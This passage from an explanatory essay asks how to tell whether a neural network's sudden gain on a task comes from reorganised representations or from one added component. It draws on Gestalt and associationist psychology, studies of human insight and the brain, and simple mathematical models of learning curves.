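# How to tell whether a neural network reorganised its representations or only gained a missing component

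## Restructuring and completion as explanations of a sudden gain

Most of a neural network's abilities improve gradually during training, but occasionally performance on a task stays near chance for a long time and then climbs steeply. Such a sudden gain has two possible explanations. The network may have reorganised what it already represented, so that it could use old knowledge in a new way. Or it may have acquired one missing component, which allowed parts that had been ready for some time to work together.

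In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists debated much the same two explanations for why a person or animal suddenly solves a problem after repeated failures. The Gestalt school, which began in Germany, held that the solver restructures their view of the problem. Associationists, many of them American behaviourists, held that the solver joins habits they already had. Neither side could easily settle the matter because the two explanations so often predict the same behaviour, and the same difficulty arises with neural networks.

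### The Gestalt account of insight

The Gestalt psychologists were responding to Edward Thorndike. From experiments with cats in puzzle boxes, Thorndike had concluded that an animal finds the right response by chance, and that satisfaction then strengthens that response while failure weakens the others. According to *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* (2023), a review of the school's ideas in light of recent evidence, a solver on this view only reproduces or modifies responses that worked before, and so never produces anything new.

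Wolfgang Köhler worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1914 to 1917 and hoped to show otherwise. In his most famous trial, an ape named Sultan had to reach a banana outside his cage with two bamboo rods. Each was too short, but the thinner one fitted into the end of the thicker. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, write that Sultan joined the rods after a few minutes. In Köhler's own report, which Graziano (1956) quotes at length in *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat*, Sultan failed for over an hour, at one point pushing one rod forward with the other until it touched the fruit. Köhler gave up and left a keeper to watch. The keeper saw Sultan sit down and play carelessly with the rods until he happened to hold them in a straight line. Sultan then pushed one into the other and ran at once to the bars. Graziano counts this as insight because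 Sultan had the solution before he had any reward, whereas Thorndike's cats opened the door first and learned how afterwards. An associationist could still make much of the chance alignment of the rods.

Max Wertheimer, the school's leading figure, preferred examples in which luck plays no part. One asks for the area of a right-angled isosceles triangle whose two equal sides have length s. Someone who follows the usual classroom method uses Pythagoras' theorem to find the base g = s√2 and the height h = s/√2, then computes ½ × g × h = s²/2. If the triangle is turned so that one of the equal sides lies flat, it can be seen as half of a square with side s, cut along the diagonal g, so its area is s²/2. Wertheimer called the first approach reproductive thinking and the second productive thinking.

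Both solutions use the same given lines and the same right angle, but the lines become parts of a different figure, and g changes from the base of a triangle to the diagonal of a square. Both also give the same answer, so an examiner who saw only the answer could not tell which solution the pupil had used. An associationist could still reply that the pupil must already know how to find the area of a square, and may have lacked only the link from this triangle to that knowledge.

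The example rests on a general claim that a part's role depends on the whole it belongs to. Kurt Koffka, another of the school's leaders, wrote that "the whole is something else than the sum of its parts" (quoted in *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*). Köhler (1929) gives a simple case in *Gestalt Psychology*. An ape reaches for a banana with a stick that has a side branch. While the branch lies parallel to the bars of the cage, it does not get in the way. The ape then pulls the stick in and reaches again from a different place, and the branch catches on a bar. The stick has not changed, but in the new arrangement the branch has become an obstacle, and after a few hard pushes the ape bites it.

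Karl Duncker found the same dependence in people. He gave them a candle, matches and a box of thumbtacks and asked them to attach a ledge for the candle to the wall. Few people found the solution, which is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. When Duncker laid the tacks beside the box instead of inside it, more people used the box as a ledge. He concluded that people had fixed on the box as a container and had to stop seeing it as one before they could use it as anything else. Duncker did not think of restructuring as a single leap. In another problem, his participants thought aloud about how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. He arranged their ideas as a tree whose branches were to send the rays by a free path, protect the healthy tissue, or weaken the rays on their way in. Only the last branch led to the answer, which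 is to aim several weak rays so that they meet in the tumour.

Wertheimer's argument about the syllogism may be the most useful of these for neural networks. An old objection held that because a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises, it teaches nothing the premises did not already contain. Levy (1981), in *‘Syllogisms in Productive Thinking’ by Max Wertheimer*, reports Wertheimer's answer that in good syllogistic reasoning the thinker restructures and recentres the material, and can reach a new and surprising insight that way. If this is right, a learner can gain an ability without gaining any new part.

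Köhler's case against learned connections rested on experience. Suppose that a man near a hot radiator feels too warm, feels an urge to move away, and moves. Köhler argued that if mere association linked these events, counting from one to twenty-six would seem just as natural a response as moving away, provided that relief had followed the counting often enough. But the man feels that the urge grows out of the heat. Köhler called this felt determination of one thing by another "insight", and stressed that it needs no invention or special intelligence. He also conceded that in hundreds of cases people have no such feeling. The argument is of little help with a network, because we can't examine its feelings, if it has any. The Gestalt school's structural claim about parts and wholes does carry over, but the school left much of it undefined. Öllinger and Goel, who think highly of the school's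 experiments, admit that its concepts were sometimes vague and hard to formalise.

### Habits already learned, and what joins them

Clark Hull, an American behaviourist, wanted to explain the same abrupt solutions without appealing to insight. An animal usually knows several routes to the same goal. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, grouped such routes into a "family" and proposed that practice on one transfers at once to all the others. A rat in a new maze gropes about until it finds the food, and soon afterwards it runs as if it were heading somewhere. In Hull's explanation, the rat has acquired one new connection, so that the sights and smells of the maze now make it anticipate eating. Because that anticipation belongs to the whole family of routes, the rat will now try a direct path that it has never run. For a while it will even make more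 errors, since it prefers blind alleys that point towards the food. A purely associative mechanism can therefore change behaviour abruptly, provided that a single new link activates many old habits. The completion explanation of sudden gains in networks descends from this idea.

Norman Maier took a position between the two camps. He let rats explore a table top and its alleys, taught them a route to food from one particular box, and then put them down beside the food with a wire cage in the way. After trying the cage, the rats went off, climbed a wall, entered the box and took the route, though they had never made the whole journey before. Maier granted that the rats had combined separate experiences, but denied that repetition or simple association could explain how they combined them. He took the same view of people. *Reasoning in Humans* (Maier, 1931) summarises an earlier study, which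 found that past experience, even when properly selected, was not enough for an original solution. An organising principle, which Maier called "direction", was also necessary.

It is not obvious whether a direction counts as completion or restructuring. If it is one more ingredient that a hint could supply, a solver who has all the others completes the set on receiving it. If it changes what the other ingredients are for, it is a restructuring. Hull complained that Maier had named the joining of the ingredients without explaining it. He agreed that chance alone would never solve problems and that something must therefore favour the right combinations, and the task was to show how.

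Graziano, then a master's student at Michigan State University, described and tested Hull's explanation. In the maze, three alleys lead from a starting box to goal boxes U, X and H, and a fourth runs from U to X. When hungry, the rats learn to run to X for food, both from the start and from U. When thirsty, they learn to run from the start to U and to H for water. The experimenter then closes the direct alley to X and puts a hungry rat in the starting box, so that it can reach the food through U but not through H. Hull reasoned that the food training makes box U evoke an anticipation of eating. When the rat later finds water in U, the reward strengthens that anticipation along with everything else the rat is doing there, and the anticipation spreads back to the choice at the start. On this account, the hungry rat has two tendencies pulling it towards U and only one towards H.

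Hull's derivation works only if the food training comes first, as the psychologist Charles Osgood had pointed out. On Maier's account the order should make no difference, because the rat has experienced all the pieces either way. When Graziano trained ten rats with food first, nine chose correctly on each of three tests. That fits both theories, but these rats had been hungry as well as thirsty during some of the water runs, had come to shy away from box H, and recoiled from its alley in the test. In a control group of twelve, trained in the same order but well fed before the water runs, 7, 9 and 10 rats chose correctly on the three tests. In a group of fifteen trained with water first, 8, 10 and 11 did. These last two groups did not differ significantly, and Graziano rejected both theories.

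That verdict is stronger than such small groups can support. Both groups leaned towards the right choice, and the control group was above chance by the third test, although by then the rats had eaten in box X twice during testing. The finding about the first group is more secure. Its nearly perfect score fitted two rival theories but probably came from avoidance, a mechanism that neither theory included. The experiment separated the two theories by changing the order of training while keeping the final test the same, which can be done much more easily with a network than with a rat.

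### Accretion, tuning and restructuring

By the 1970s psychologists had begun to describe knowledge as a set of structures in memory, and the old dispute became one about kinds of learning. David Rumelhart, who later co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, classified these kinds of learning with Donald Norman at the University of California, San Diego. Their unit of knowledge was the schema, a network of relations with open slots. A schema for farming, for example, relates land, a person, crops or animals, and buildings, and the details of a particular carrot farm fill the slots.

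Rumelhart and Norman (1976), in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring*, distinguished three ways such a memory can change. Accretion adds facts to existing schemata, as when someone learns a telephone number. Tuning adjusts a schema while keeping its basic relational structure. For example, a child who says "oneth" and "twoth" is applying a good rule too widely, and tuning narrows its range. Restructuring creates new schemata, which impose a new organisation on what memory already holds. They thought the learner most often does this by copying an old schema and altering it. For example, a person who has never met a rhombus can form the idea by changing a square in the way that turns a rectangle into a parallelogram.

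Rumelhart and Norman wrote of a "click of comprehension" that sometimes accompanies restructuring, when a large body of poorly organised information falls into place. They also thought that restructuring first needs a critical mass of accumulated facts, so a long accumulation and a sudden reorganisation can belong to the same episode of learning. Their account blurs the distinction between restructuring and completion, because a new schema is both an added part and a new organisation, and a learner who acquired one missing link would report the same click. They acknowledged that they knew little about how new schemata arise, and they could not inspect a learner's memory partway through learning.

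### What a researcher can see inside a network

A researcher can examine the representations inside a neural network directly. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each input gives every unit a numerical value called its activation. The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. If French sentences all lie further along one direction than other sentences do, that direction is the network's feature for French. The network's *feature geometry* is the set of angles and distances among such representations. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The components may be features, single units or attention heads, which are the parts of a language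 model that move information from one word to another. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. Researchers who keep many checkpoints can examine the network just before and just after an ability appeared. *Ablation* means removing a component's activity, or replacing it with a neutral value such as its average, to see what the network can no longer do.

The target task is the task on which performance rises suddenly, and the component tasks are the simpler tasks that it draws on.

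### Working definitions

A sudden gain on a target task is completion if one added part explains it while the earlier parts remain and keep their roles. The gain is restructuring if it comes from a change in how existing representations relate to one another or in what they do.

An imaginary language model can name the country where a famous person was born, and can name the capital of any country, but fails when asked for the capital of the country where the person was born. Later in training it begins to succeed. One explanation would be completion, in which an attention head has formed that carries the country, once the model has found it, to the place where the capital lookup takes its input. Both lookups would work as before, and ablating the new head would make the model fail the combined question but still answer the two simpler ones. Another explanation would be restructuring. The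 model may have represented France in one direction when it was the answer to a question about birth, and in an unrelated direction when it was the starting point of a question about capitals. Training gradually aligned the two sets of directions, so the output of one lookup now serves as input to the other. In this case the gain comes from a changed relation between existing representations, with no new component.

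A sudden gain can also come from strengthening alone, in which the same parts do the same job with larger effect. Suppose the imaginary model had the connecting head from early on, but the head added little to the right answer's score. At three successive checkpoints the right capital scores 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, while a wrong answer stays at 2.0. A model that always gives its highest-scoring answer is wrong at the first two checkpoints and right at the third. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the right answer's score rose by 0.2 at each step.

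The remaining possibility is a shift between two mechanisms that were both already present. The model might have both memorised the correct capital for each person in its training data and linked the two lookups, with the memorised answers dominating the output. For people outside the training data, the memorised table yields only noise. When the table's influence fades, performance on new people jumps, although the model has built nothing new at that moment. Abraham Luchins demonstrated something similar in people, in experiments that Öllinger and Goel recount. He gave them jugs of three sizes, A, B and C, and a series of problems they could solve by filling B and pouring off A once and C twice. Then he set a problem with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. People who had learned the procedure kept using it (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), while people without the practice poured 3 from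 23. The practised group could presumably have done this subtraction all along, so a sudden change to the short method would have added nothing to what they knew. A Gestalt psychologist might still have called that change a restructuring, since it breaks a fixed way of seeing the problem, but the definition used here is narrower.

It is also narrower in how it treats a part's role. If every part's role depends on the whole, then adding a part to a network changes the role of all the others, and completion becomes impossible by definition. To avoid this, a part counts as keeping its role when it still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, even if a new component now uses those outputs. Under this rule, the lookup of capitals in the imaginary model keeps its role after the new head forms. Where the rule draws the line is open to dispute, and it may fail in real networks, where one component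 often has several jobs. None of the definitions specifies how fast the network changes internally. An added part may form slowly, or a geometry may change slowly, while performance on the target task jumps.

Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish these outcomes. Experiments and brain recordings test whether people solving problems restructure them as the Gestalt school supposed. Learning curves, together with simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, show what shape of gain each explanation allows. Researchers can measure how feature geometry changes between checkpoints, trace circuits to find out whether earlier components take part in the new ability, and ablate those components before and after the gain. They can also intervene in training by blocking part of the network or changing the order of its tasks. Researchers have applied many of these methods together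 to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

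## Studies of human problem solving and of the brain

### Representational change theory and its critics

Psychologists who wanted to test the Gestalt account first had to say more precisely what restructuring involves. The best-known attempt is representational change theory, which Stellan Ohlsson began to set out in the 1980s and later tested with Günther Knoblich and others. It combines the Gestalt idea that solvers must restructure the problem with the view that problem solving is a conscious search through possible moves. According to the summary in *Intuition and Insight*, a review of theories of sudden solutions, prior knowledge leads solvers to assume constraints that the problem does not impose. They try only what those constraints allow, run out of ideas and reach an impasse, and they make progress again only when they drop a constraint.

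The standard test uses false sums in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which people must correct by moving one stick. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2021) used two of them. In VIII = VI + IV, moving the upright stick of VI to the front turns it into IV, and four plus four makes eight. Most people expect to change the numbers in a sum. In VI = VI + VI, no change to the numbers works. The solver has to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat to make a second equals sign, which gives VI = VI = VI. To see this, people must give up the assumptions that only numbers can change and that an equation has just one equals sign.

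In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued that ordinary search and relevant knowledge are enough to explain such solutions. They studied the nine-dot problem, in which people must join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend outside the square, and the Gestalt explanation was that people fail because they treat the square as a boundary. Weisberg and Alba told people to go outside it. If the boundary had been the only obstacle, people should then have solved the problem at once, but Bilalić and colleagues recount that they did not. In Weisberg and Alba's view, these people still did not know how to draw such lines and had to find out by searching.

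Ohlsson's theory is consistent with this result, because he held that people may need several more steps to reach the solution after restructuring a problem, and that the solution feels sudden only when few steps remain. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a hint that fails to help no longer counts against it.

Theories of restructuring run several claims together. In *Obstacles in Investigating the Role of Restructuring in Insightful Problem Solving*, Ash, Cushen and Wiley (2009) separated three of them: that a problem is hard because people start with the wrong representation of it (representational difficulty), that they solve it by changing that representation (representational change), and that progress comes in a jump (discontinuity). They argued that each claim needs its own evidence before anyone proposes a special restructuring mechanism.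 Only representational change separates restructuring from completion, because someone who lacks a single fact can also get stuck and then jump to the solution after learning it.

### Ratings and eye movements

Early evidence for discontinuity came in the 1980s, when Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution while they worked. They could judge their progress on algebra problems but not on insight problems. Ohlsson himself doubted that this proved much, and suggested that a complete solution may seem to appear suddenly only because people have no access to the processes that produced it.

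Francis Durso, Cornelia Rea and Tom Dayton (1994) tried to measure the representation directly. They gave people a word puzzle and, at intervals, asked them to rate how closely pairs of its words were related. The ratings give a rough map of how a person connects the concepts. Bilalić and colleagues report that, on average, people rated the pairs relevant to the solution as more closely related as they approached it. Durso and colleagues concluded that insight comes suddenly, but that "a long fuse warns of the impending reorganization".

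The averaging weakens that conclusion. Suppose ten solvers each switch from a rating of 0 to a rating of 1, each in a different tenth of the solving time. The group average climbs evenly from 0.1 to 1, although nobody gives an intermediate rating. Repeated ratings may also have drawn people's attention to the important words. To avoid averaging, Patrick Cushen and Jennifer Wiley (2012) analysed each person separately on a puzzle about a triangle of circles, and found sudden changes in 68% of cases and gradual ones in 32%. When Amory Danek and colleagues (2018) did much the same with 18 magic tricks, 14% of correct solutions followed a sudden pattern, 10% followed a gradual one, and most fitted neither.

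The maps could in principle separate restructuring from completion, regardless of their timing. If the solver lacked one link, the rating of the pair it joins should rise while the other ratings stay the same. If the solver restructured the problem, many ratings should shift together, and some should fall. Bilalić and colleagues report that ratings rose only for the solution-relevant pairs, which is compatible with both explanations.

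Researchers can track eye movements without interrupting the solver. In 2001 Knoblich, Ohlsson and Gary Raney tracked the gaze of 24 people working on III = III + III. Solvers and non-solvers both began by looking mostly at the numbers, and the eventual solvers turned to the operators only in the final third of the session. But a session lasted about five minutes, so a third of it is too long to show whether the shift was sudden or gradual.

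Bilalić and colleagues divided each person's solving time into ten equal parts. Of their 78 psychology students, 73 gave usable data on an ordinary sum and 61 on a harder one that needs a second equals sign. Within five minutes, 70% solved the ordinary sum and 43% the harder one. On the harder sum, everyone first looked at the numbers more than three times as much as at the operators. Those who went on to solve it were already looking more at the plus sign by about 60% of the way through. Independent raters then classified each of the 26 solvers. They judged 14 gradual and seven sudden, and could not classify the other five. People who turned to the plus sign earlier also found their solution less sudden and less surprising.

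These results are better evidence of representational difficulty than of representational change. They show that people first attend to the wrong parts of the sum, but not how people interpret the plus sign when they look at it. Someone who simply tried every stick in turn would also reach the plus sign after trying all the sticks in the numbers.

The hints in the experiment bear more directly on completion. After five minutes, the 35 people still stuck were told that they could change the operators too. If this fact had been the last missing piece, they should have solved the sum almost immediately. Only two did so within 20 seconds, and a further 15% of the whole group did within two minutes. A second hint, that they could change only the operators, again produced two solutions within 20 seconds and added 23% in the end. The hints drew people's eyes to the operators, but those who never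 found the answer eventually went back to the numbers, despite having the missing fact. A Gestalt psychologist would say they had not restructured the problem, while Weisberg and Alba would say they had not searched well enough after learning the fact.

The same research group later changed its mind about the timing. In *Tracing cognitive processes in insight problem solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) argue that analysis of variance, which Bilalić and colleagues had used for their group results, cannot capture a sudden change because it compares the averages of the ten time periods as separate categories and ignores the shape of the curve through them. Graf and colleagues instead used generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve of any shape, and change-point analysis, which is used to find the point where a trend breaks. With both methods, they found an abrupt change in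 representation that analysis of variance had missed. They also found that hints altered the course of the restructuring, so giving solvers the missing piece may not reproduce what happens when they find it themselves.

Better statistics cannot fully settle the matter. If someone took five minutes, each tenth of that time lasts 30 seconds, so a shift that takes 20 seconds can look the same as one that takes a fraction of a second. Similarly, a change that falls between two checkpoints of a neural network looks abrupt however long it took.

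### Solutions that feel sudden and solutions that restructure

Many experiments avoid these difficulties by asking people whether they had an "Aha!" experience and treating the solutions that came with one as restructured. *The Aha! moment* (2021) tested whether "Aha!" experiences and restructuring go together. Forty-two participants worked on 70 puzzles where they had to find a word that goes with each of three given words. After each puzzle they reported how sudden the solution felt, how sure they were of it, and whether they had reached an impasse or restructured the problem.

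The experiment tested a theory that Weisberg proposed in 2015, which moved him somewhat closer to the Gestalt position. He now held that restructuring distinguishes insight, but that it mostly happens through ordinary conscious thinking, with unconscious processes taking over only after an impasse. As he predicted, people had insights without first reaching an impasse. They reported restructuring more often before insight solutions than before others, but they also reported it before some solutions reached without insight. If those reports are accurate, a gradual solution can involve restructuring, and restructuring may well be absent from a sudden one. However, people may not know when they have restructured a problem, so the reports may be wrong.

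Lee (2015), in *Support for Gestalt Versus Business-As-Usual Theories of Insight Depends on Operational Definition*, found that the evidence for each theory changes with how insight is measured. "Business as usual" is the label for views like Weisberg and Alba's. If restructuring is controlled and effortful, people with a larger working memory should be better at it, whereas if it is automatic, working memory should matter little. Earlier studies had disagreed about this. Lee gave 102 undergraduates working memory tasks and six classic insight problems. She identified insight in two ways, from the participants' own ratings of confidence, suddenness and effort, and from signs of impasse as they thought aloud. The two measures gave clearly different patterns, which together reproduced the contradictory results of the earlier studies. Lee concluded that the ratings do not validly measure insight.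 On the same data, impasse could instead be the poor measure, especially since *The Aha! moment* found insights without an impasse.

Wiley and Danek (2024), in *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving*, reviewed both lines of research and stressed that "Aha!" experiences sometimes occur without restructuring, and restructuring without them. The feeling also could not be used to distinguish restructuring from completion, for the same reason that Rumelhart and Norman's "click of comprehension" could not.

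### Activity in the brain before and after a solution

Brain scans let researchers compare representations without relying on what people say about them. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, scanned 31 people while they tried to identify objects in Mooney images, which are pictures reduced to black and white patches. The patches look meaningless until the viewer groups them differently and sees, say, a dog. Participants rated how sudden, certain and pleasant each solution was, and the researchers summed these ratings to measure insight.

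The researchers recorded the pattern of activity in six visual regions half a second after the image appeared and again when the person pressed a button to signal a solution. They correlated the two patterns and treated a lower correlation as a greater change. Across all six regions, the correlation was not significantly related to insight (p = 0.17). In two regions that help recognise objects, a part of the lateral occipital cortex and the rear part of the fusiform gyrus, greater insight was associated with greater change. These effects were very small, with standardised slopes of 0.02 and 0.01.

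In a second analysis, Becker and colleagues tested whether the change made the patterns more meaningful. They used two artificial networks, AlexNet, trained to classify images, and Word2Vec, trained on text, and compared which objects each network represented as similar with which images evoked similar brain activity. In both regions the match was better after the solution than before it, and it improved more when insight was stronger, with slopes of about 0.06.

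This is probably the most direct evidence so far that a representation in the human brain changes when a person suddenly understands something. But it does not show that the representation was restructured rather than completed. If recognition left the old pattern intact and added a new pattern for "dog", the correlation between before and after would also fall. The match with AlexNet and Word2Vec would also rise, because the added pattern would carry the object's meaning. To distinguish restructuring from completion, one would have to test whether the later pattern still contains the earlier one. Timing is also a problem. People solved high-insight images in about 2.7 seconds and low-insight ones in about 5.1, while the signal that a scanner measures lags behind neural activity by several seconds, so the before and after measurements overlap to different degrees for the two kinds of image.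 Becker and colleagues included response time in their statistical models, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### One fact that joins two orderings

In some learning experiments, people learn a single new fact that should affect many things they already know. They first learn that A ranks above B, B above C and C above D, and separately that E ranks above F, F above G and G above H. Then they learn that D ranks above E. People and monkeys can soon answer questions about pairs they have never seen together, such as B and G.

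If the learner solves the problem by completion, it keeps both lists as they were, adds the link from D to E, and answers the question by stepping along the chain from B to G. Pairs that lie further apart should then be harder, because they need more steps. But in experiments on single lists, animals and people do better on distant pairs than on neighbours, which suggests that they place the items along a scale and compare positions. If they do the same with two lists, joining them means moving all the items of at least one list to new positions on the scale. This is restructuring, because it changes the relations among the same items.

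Stephanie Nelli and colleagues (2023) looked for such a movement in the brain. They taught people an order among unfamiliar objects in each of two contexts, then briefly showed them how the two orders joined. Scans afterwards showed that the objects' representations in frontal and parietal areas had rapidly rearranged. Medical Xpress' *Exploring how the human brain and artificial neural networks assemble knowledge* (2023) relates this to earlier evidence that the parietal cortex holds abstract representations that change as people learn. Artificial networks normally learn slowly from many examples, so Nelli and colleagues also adapted a standard training method to let a network reassemble its knowledge in a similar way.

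*An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (Miconi and Kay, 2023) describes a network that shows more clearly how one fact can move items that are not in front of the learner. The network has 200 interconnected neurons, and each connection has a fixed part and a plastic part. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusted the fixed parts over many episodes, each with a new random order of four to nine items. Within an episode, only the plastic parts changed. On each of 30 trials, the network chose between two items and then received a signal indicating whether it was right.

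In the trained network, the plastic weights P change at each step roughly according to

P(t+1) ≈ P(t) + m(t) x(t−1) r(t−2)ᵀ

where r(t−2) is the neurons' firing two steps earlier, x(t−1) is the activation one step later, and m(t) is a signal, produced by the network itself, that controls how much it learns. The rule has an important consequence. An item can change its position only if its representation is active at the time. Miconi and Kay found that the network meets this condition by bringing back, on each trial, the items that it had previously seen paired with the two on show. When D and E appear, C and F can become active as well, so the network can also adjust their ranks.

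Miconi and Kay tested 2,000 copies of the network with ten trials on the first list, ten on the second and four on the linking pair. The network joined the lists without being trained to do so. Like monkeys, it did worst on pairs next to the join. In a control experiment, they gave it one trial with E and F in place of the link, and it then scored well below chance on neighbouring pairs from different lists. It ranked E above D because E was at the top of its list and D was at the bottom of the other. Both lists already lay on one scale, and the linking fact moved items along it.

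Some training runs produced a different strategy that did slightly worse on single lists and could not join two lists, even with the same linking fact. In the successful networks, training had already built the capacity to bring earlier items back, and the new fact activated it. The new fact changed how the old items were arranged inside these networks. One could call the fact a missing piece, since the network can't join the lists without it, but it is information about the task. A single new input can therefore trigger restructuring, so a sudden gain after one added lesson is not enough to show that a network only gained a missing component.

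### Reused and new patterns in motor cortex

Experiments with monkeys have also tested whether learning draws on activity patterns that the brain already produces or requires new ones. Neuroscientists treat the activity of recorded neurons as points in a space, as with the units of an artificial network. Because neurons tend to rise and fall together, the points usually lie close to a surface, called the neural manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, explains that methods for finding this surface make different assumptions about the data, and that the choice of method can affect the conclusions.

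Patrick Sadtler and colleagues used a brain-computer interface, in which a monkey moves a cursor on a screen with activity in its motor cortex, and the experimenter decides which activity produces which movement. They then changed this mapping in one of two ways. After the first kind of change, the monkey could still control the cursor with patterns from the existing manifold, but had to use them for different movements. After the second, it needed patterns outside the manifold. Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, report that monkeys learned the first kind of change in minutes to hours. They could not learn the second in a single session, though progressive training over several days, which Emily Oby and colleagues later studied, made it possible. Matthew Golub and colleagues found that monkeys adapted within a session by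 keeping the same repertoire of patterns and assigning them to different movements.

Completion would add a new pattern while the old ones kept their uses. Golub and colleagues found something closer to restructuring, because the patterns stayed and their uses changed. This learning was fast, while learning new patterns took days. At least in this setting, a rapid gain is more likely to come from reassigning old patterns than from building a new one.

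This may not hold for artificial networks. Feulner and Clopath simulated the experiment with a recurrent network and gave each neuron an exact error signal. The network learned both kinds of change equally well, and its connections changed by similar amounts. Changes within the manifold became easier only when they made the error signal noisy or incomplete, or held many of the connections fixed. Artificial networks are usually trained with exact error signals, so the monkeys' slowness to learn new patterns may reflect poor feedback to their neurons. Geometry also needs careful interpretation, because in the simulations connections could change substantially while the manifold stayed nearly the same, and a network could perform well with a manifold that overlapped little with the original.

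Human studies have so far given mixed results. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* followed one user of a brain-computer interface. Her brain's representation of her fingers hardly changed over weeks, even though its layout caused errors. She received only delayed feedback after each attempt, and the researchers did not alter how the interface converted her brain activity into output. In *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*, the shape of people's brain activity patterns changed when the interface stayed fixed, but not when it kept adapting to them. Whether a representation changes therefore depends partly on whether the task encourages the change.

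A recent experiment comes closer to showing completion in the brain. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, taught three macaques to press one of two buttons in response to unfamiliar images. In each session the monkeys worked through new pairs of images, one pair at a time, and returned to the first pair. Two of them then had to learn that pair with the buttons reversed. Later pairs generally took fewer trials, but the reversal took more. One monkey averaged 109 trials on the first pair, 53 on the second and 145 on the reversal.

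The researchers trained a decoder, a program that reads the monkey's choice from activity in its premotor cortex, on recordings from the first pair of images. It still worked on later pairs, so the monkeys were using much the same activity for the same decision. A decoder for the images failed when the first pair returned, although the images were identical. The directions of activity that carried the decision were nearly at right angles to those that carried the image, about 81 degrees in one session, so activity for new images could vary without disturbing the decision. This resembles completion in that the decision pattern keeps its role while the animal learns to connect a new image to it.

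In the reversal, the images and arm movements were the same as before, so the old pattern should have returned if it merely reflected the direction of the movement, but it did not. Across tasks, the more closely the pattern matched the one from the first pair, the fewer trials the monkey needed, and this accounted for about half of the variation (R² of 0.47 and 0.49 in the two animals). But each figure comes from only three sessions, and the reversal always came last, so fatigue or the difficulty of reversing a rule could produce much of the relationship. Tian and colleagues did not disrupt the pattern to see whether learning would slow down, so its reuse may have caused the faster learning or only accompanied it.

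## Learning curves and exactly solvable models

A learning curve plots a network's performance on a task against the amount of training, and it is usually the first evidence of a sudden gain. Completion and restructuring would both be expected to produce a steep rise, so the rise alone does not distinguish them. Some models are so simple that researchers can follow every step of their learning mathematically and compare each curve with its actual cause. These models also produce steep rises, sometimes from processes that run at a constant pace, so a steep rise does not necessarily mean that something particular happened inside the network at that moment.

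### Abilities that need several skills at once

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each training picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, and came with a code specifying its shape, colour and size. The researchers trained the models on only some of the combinations, then asked them to generate the others. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties from the nearest training pictures. Classifiers estimated the probabilities that a generated picture had the right shape, colour and size, and the model's score was the product of the three.

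The models learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but for some time they still drew almost everything in red, the more common colour. They could not draw small blue triangles until around the 40th epoch, when their score jumped. The score behaves like the product of the probabilities of getting shape, size and colour right, so one low probability keeps it low. If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, their average is 0.67 but their product is only 0.09. If the colour probability then rises to 0.95, the average rises to 0.95 and the product to 0.86.

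Okawa and colleagues described this effect with a formula. Suppose an ability needs n skills, and at each training step the network has a probability p of acquiring any skill it still lacks. After t steps it still lacks a given skill with probability (1 − p)^t, so it has acquired the skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. If the network learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them is the product of n such terms:

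P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 0.01 and an ability that needs eight skills, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill | All eight skills |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

One can also solve the formula for the time at which the ability reaches a chosen probability P*:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step

With p = 0.01, a single skill has an even chance of being learned within 69 steps. For eight skills, the chance that all have been learned reaches one half after 248 steps, and for sixteen, after 315. The waiting time therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of skills.

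The probability takes about 219 steps to climb from 0.1 to 0.9 with one skill and about 294 with eight, so the climb is slower with eight. It looks abrupt because the probability first stays below 0.1 for nearly 140 steps. Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, which is true only relative to this wait.

The formula does not favour either explanation, because it does not depend on what the eight requirements are. If each skill is all or nothing, the ability appears in any one training run at the step when the last skill arrives, which is completion, and the smooth curve describes only the average over many runs. But 1 − (1 − p)^t could also be the accuracy of a skill that improves gradually. If errors in the eight skills are independent, the overall accuracy is again the product of the eight accuracies, and the same curve describes strengthening. It could even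 describe restructuring, if the requirements were eight pairs of representations that had to become aligned.

Its assumptions can also fail. When Okawa and colleagues trained an existing model further on certain new combinations, the model forgot old concepts as the new ones overwrote them.

### The order in which language models learn

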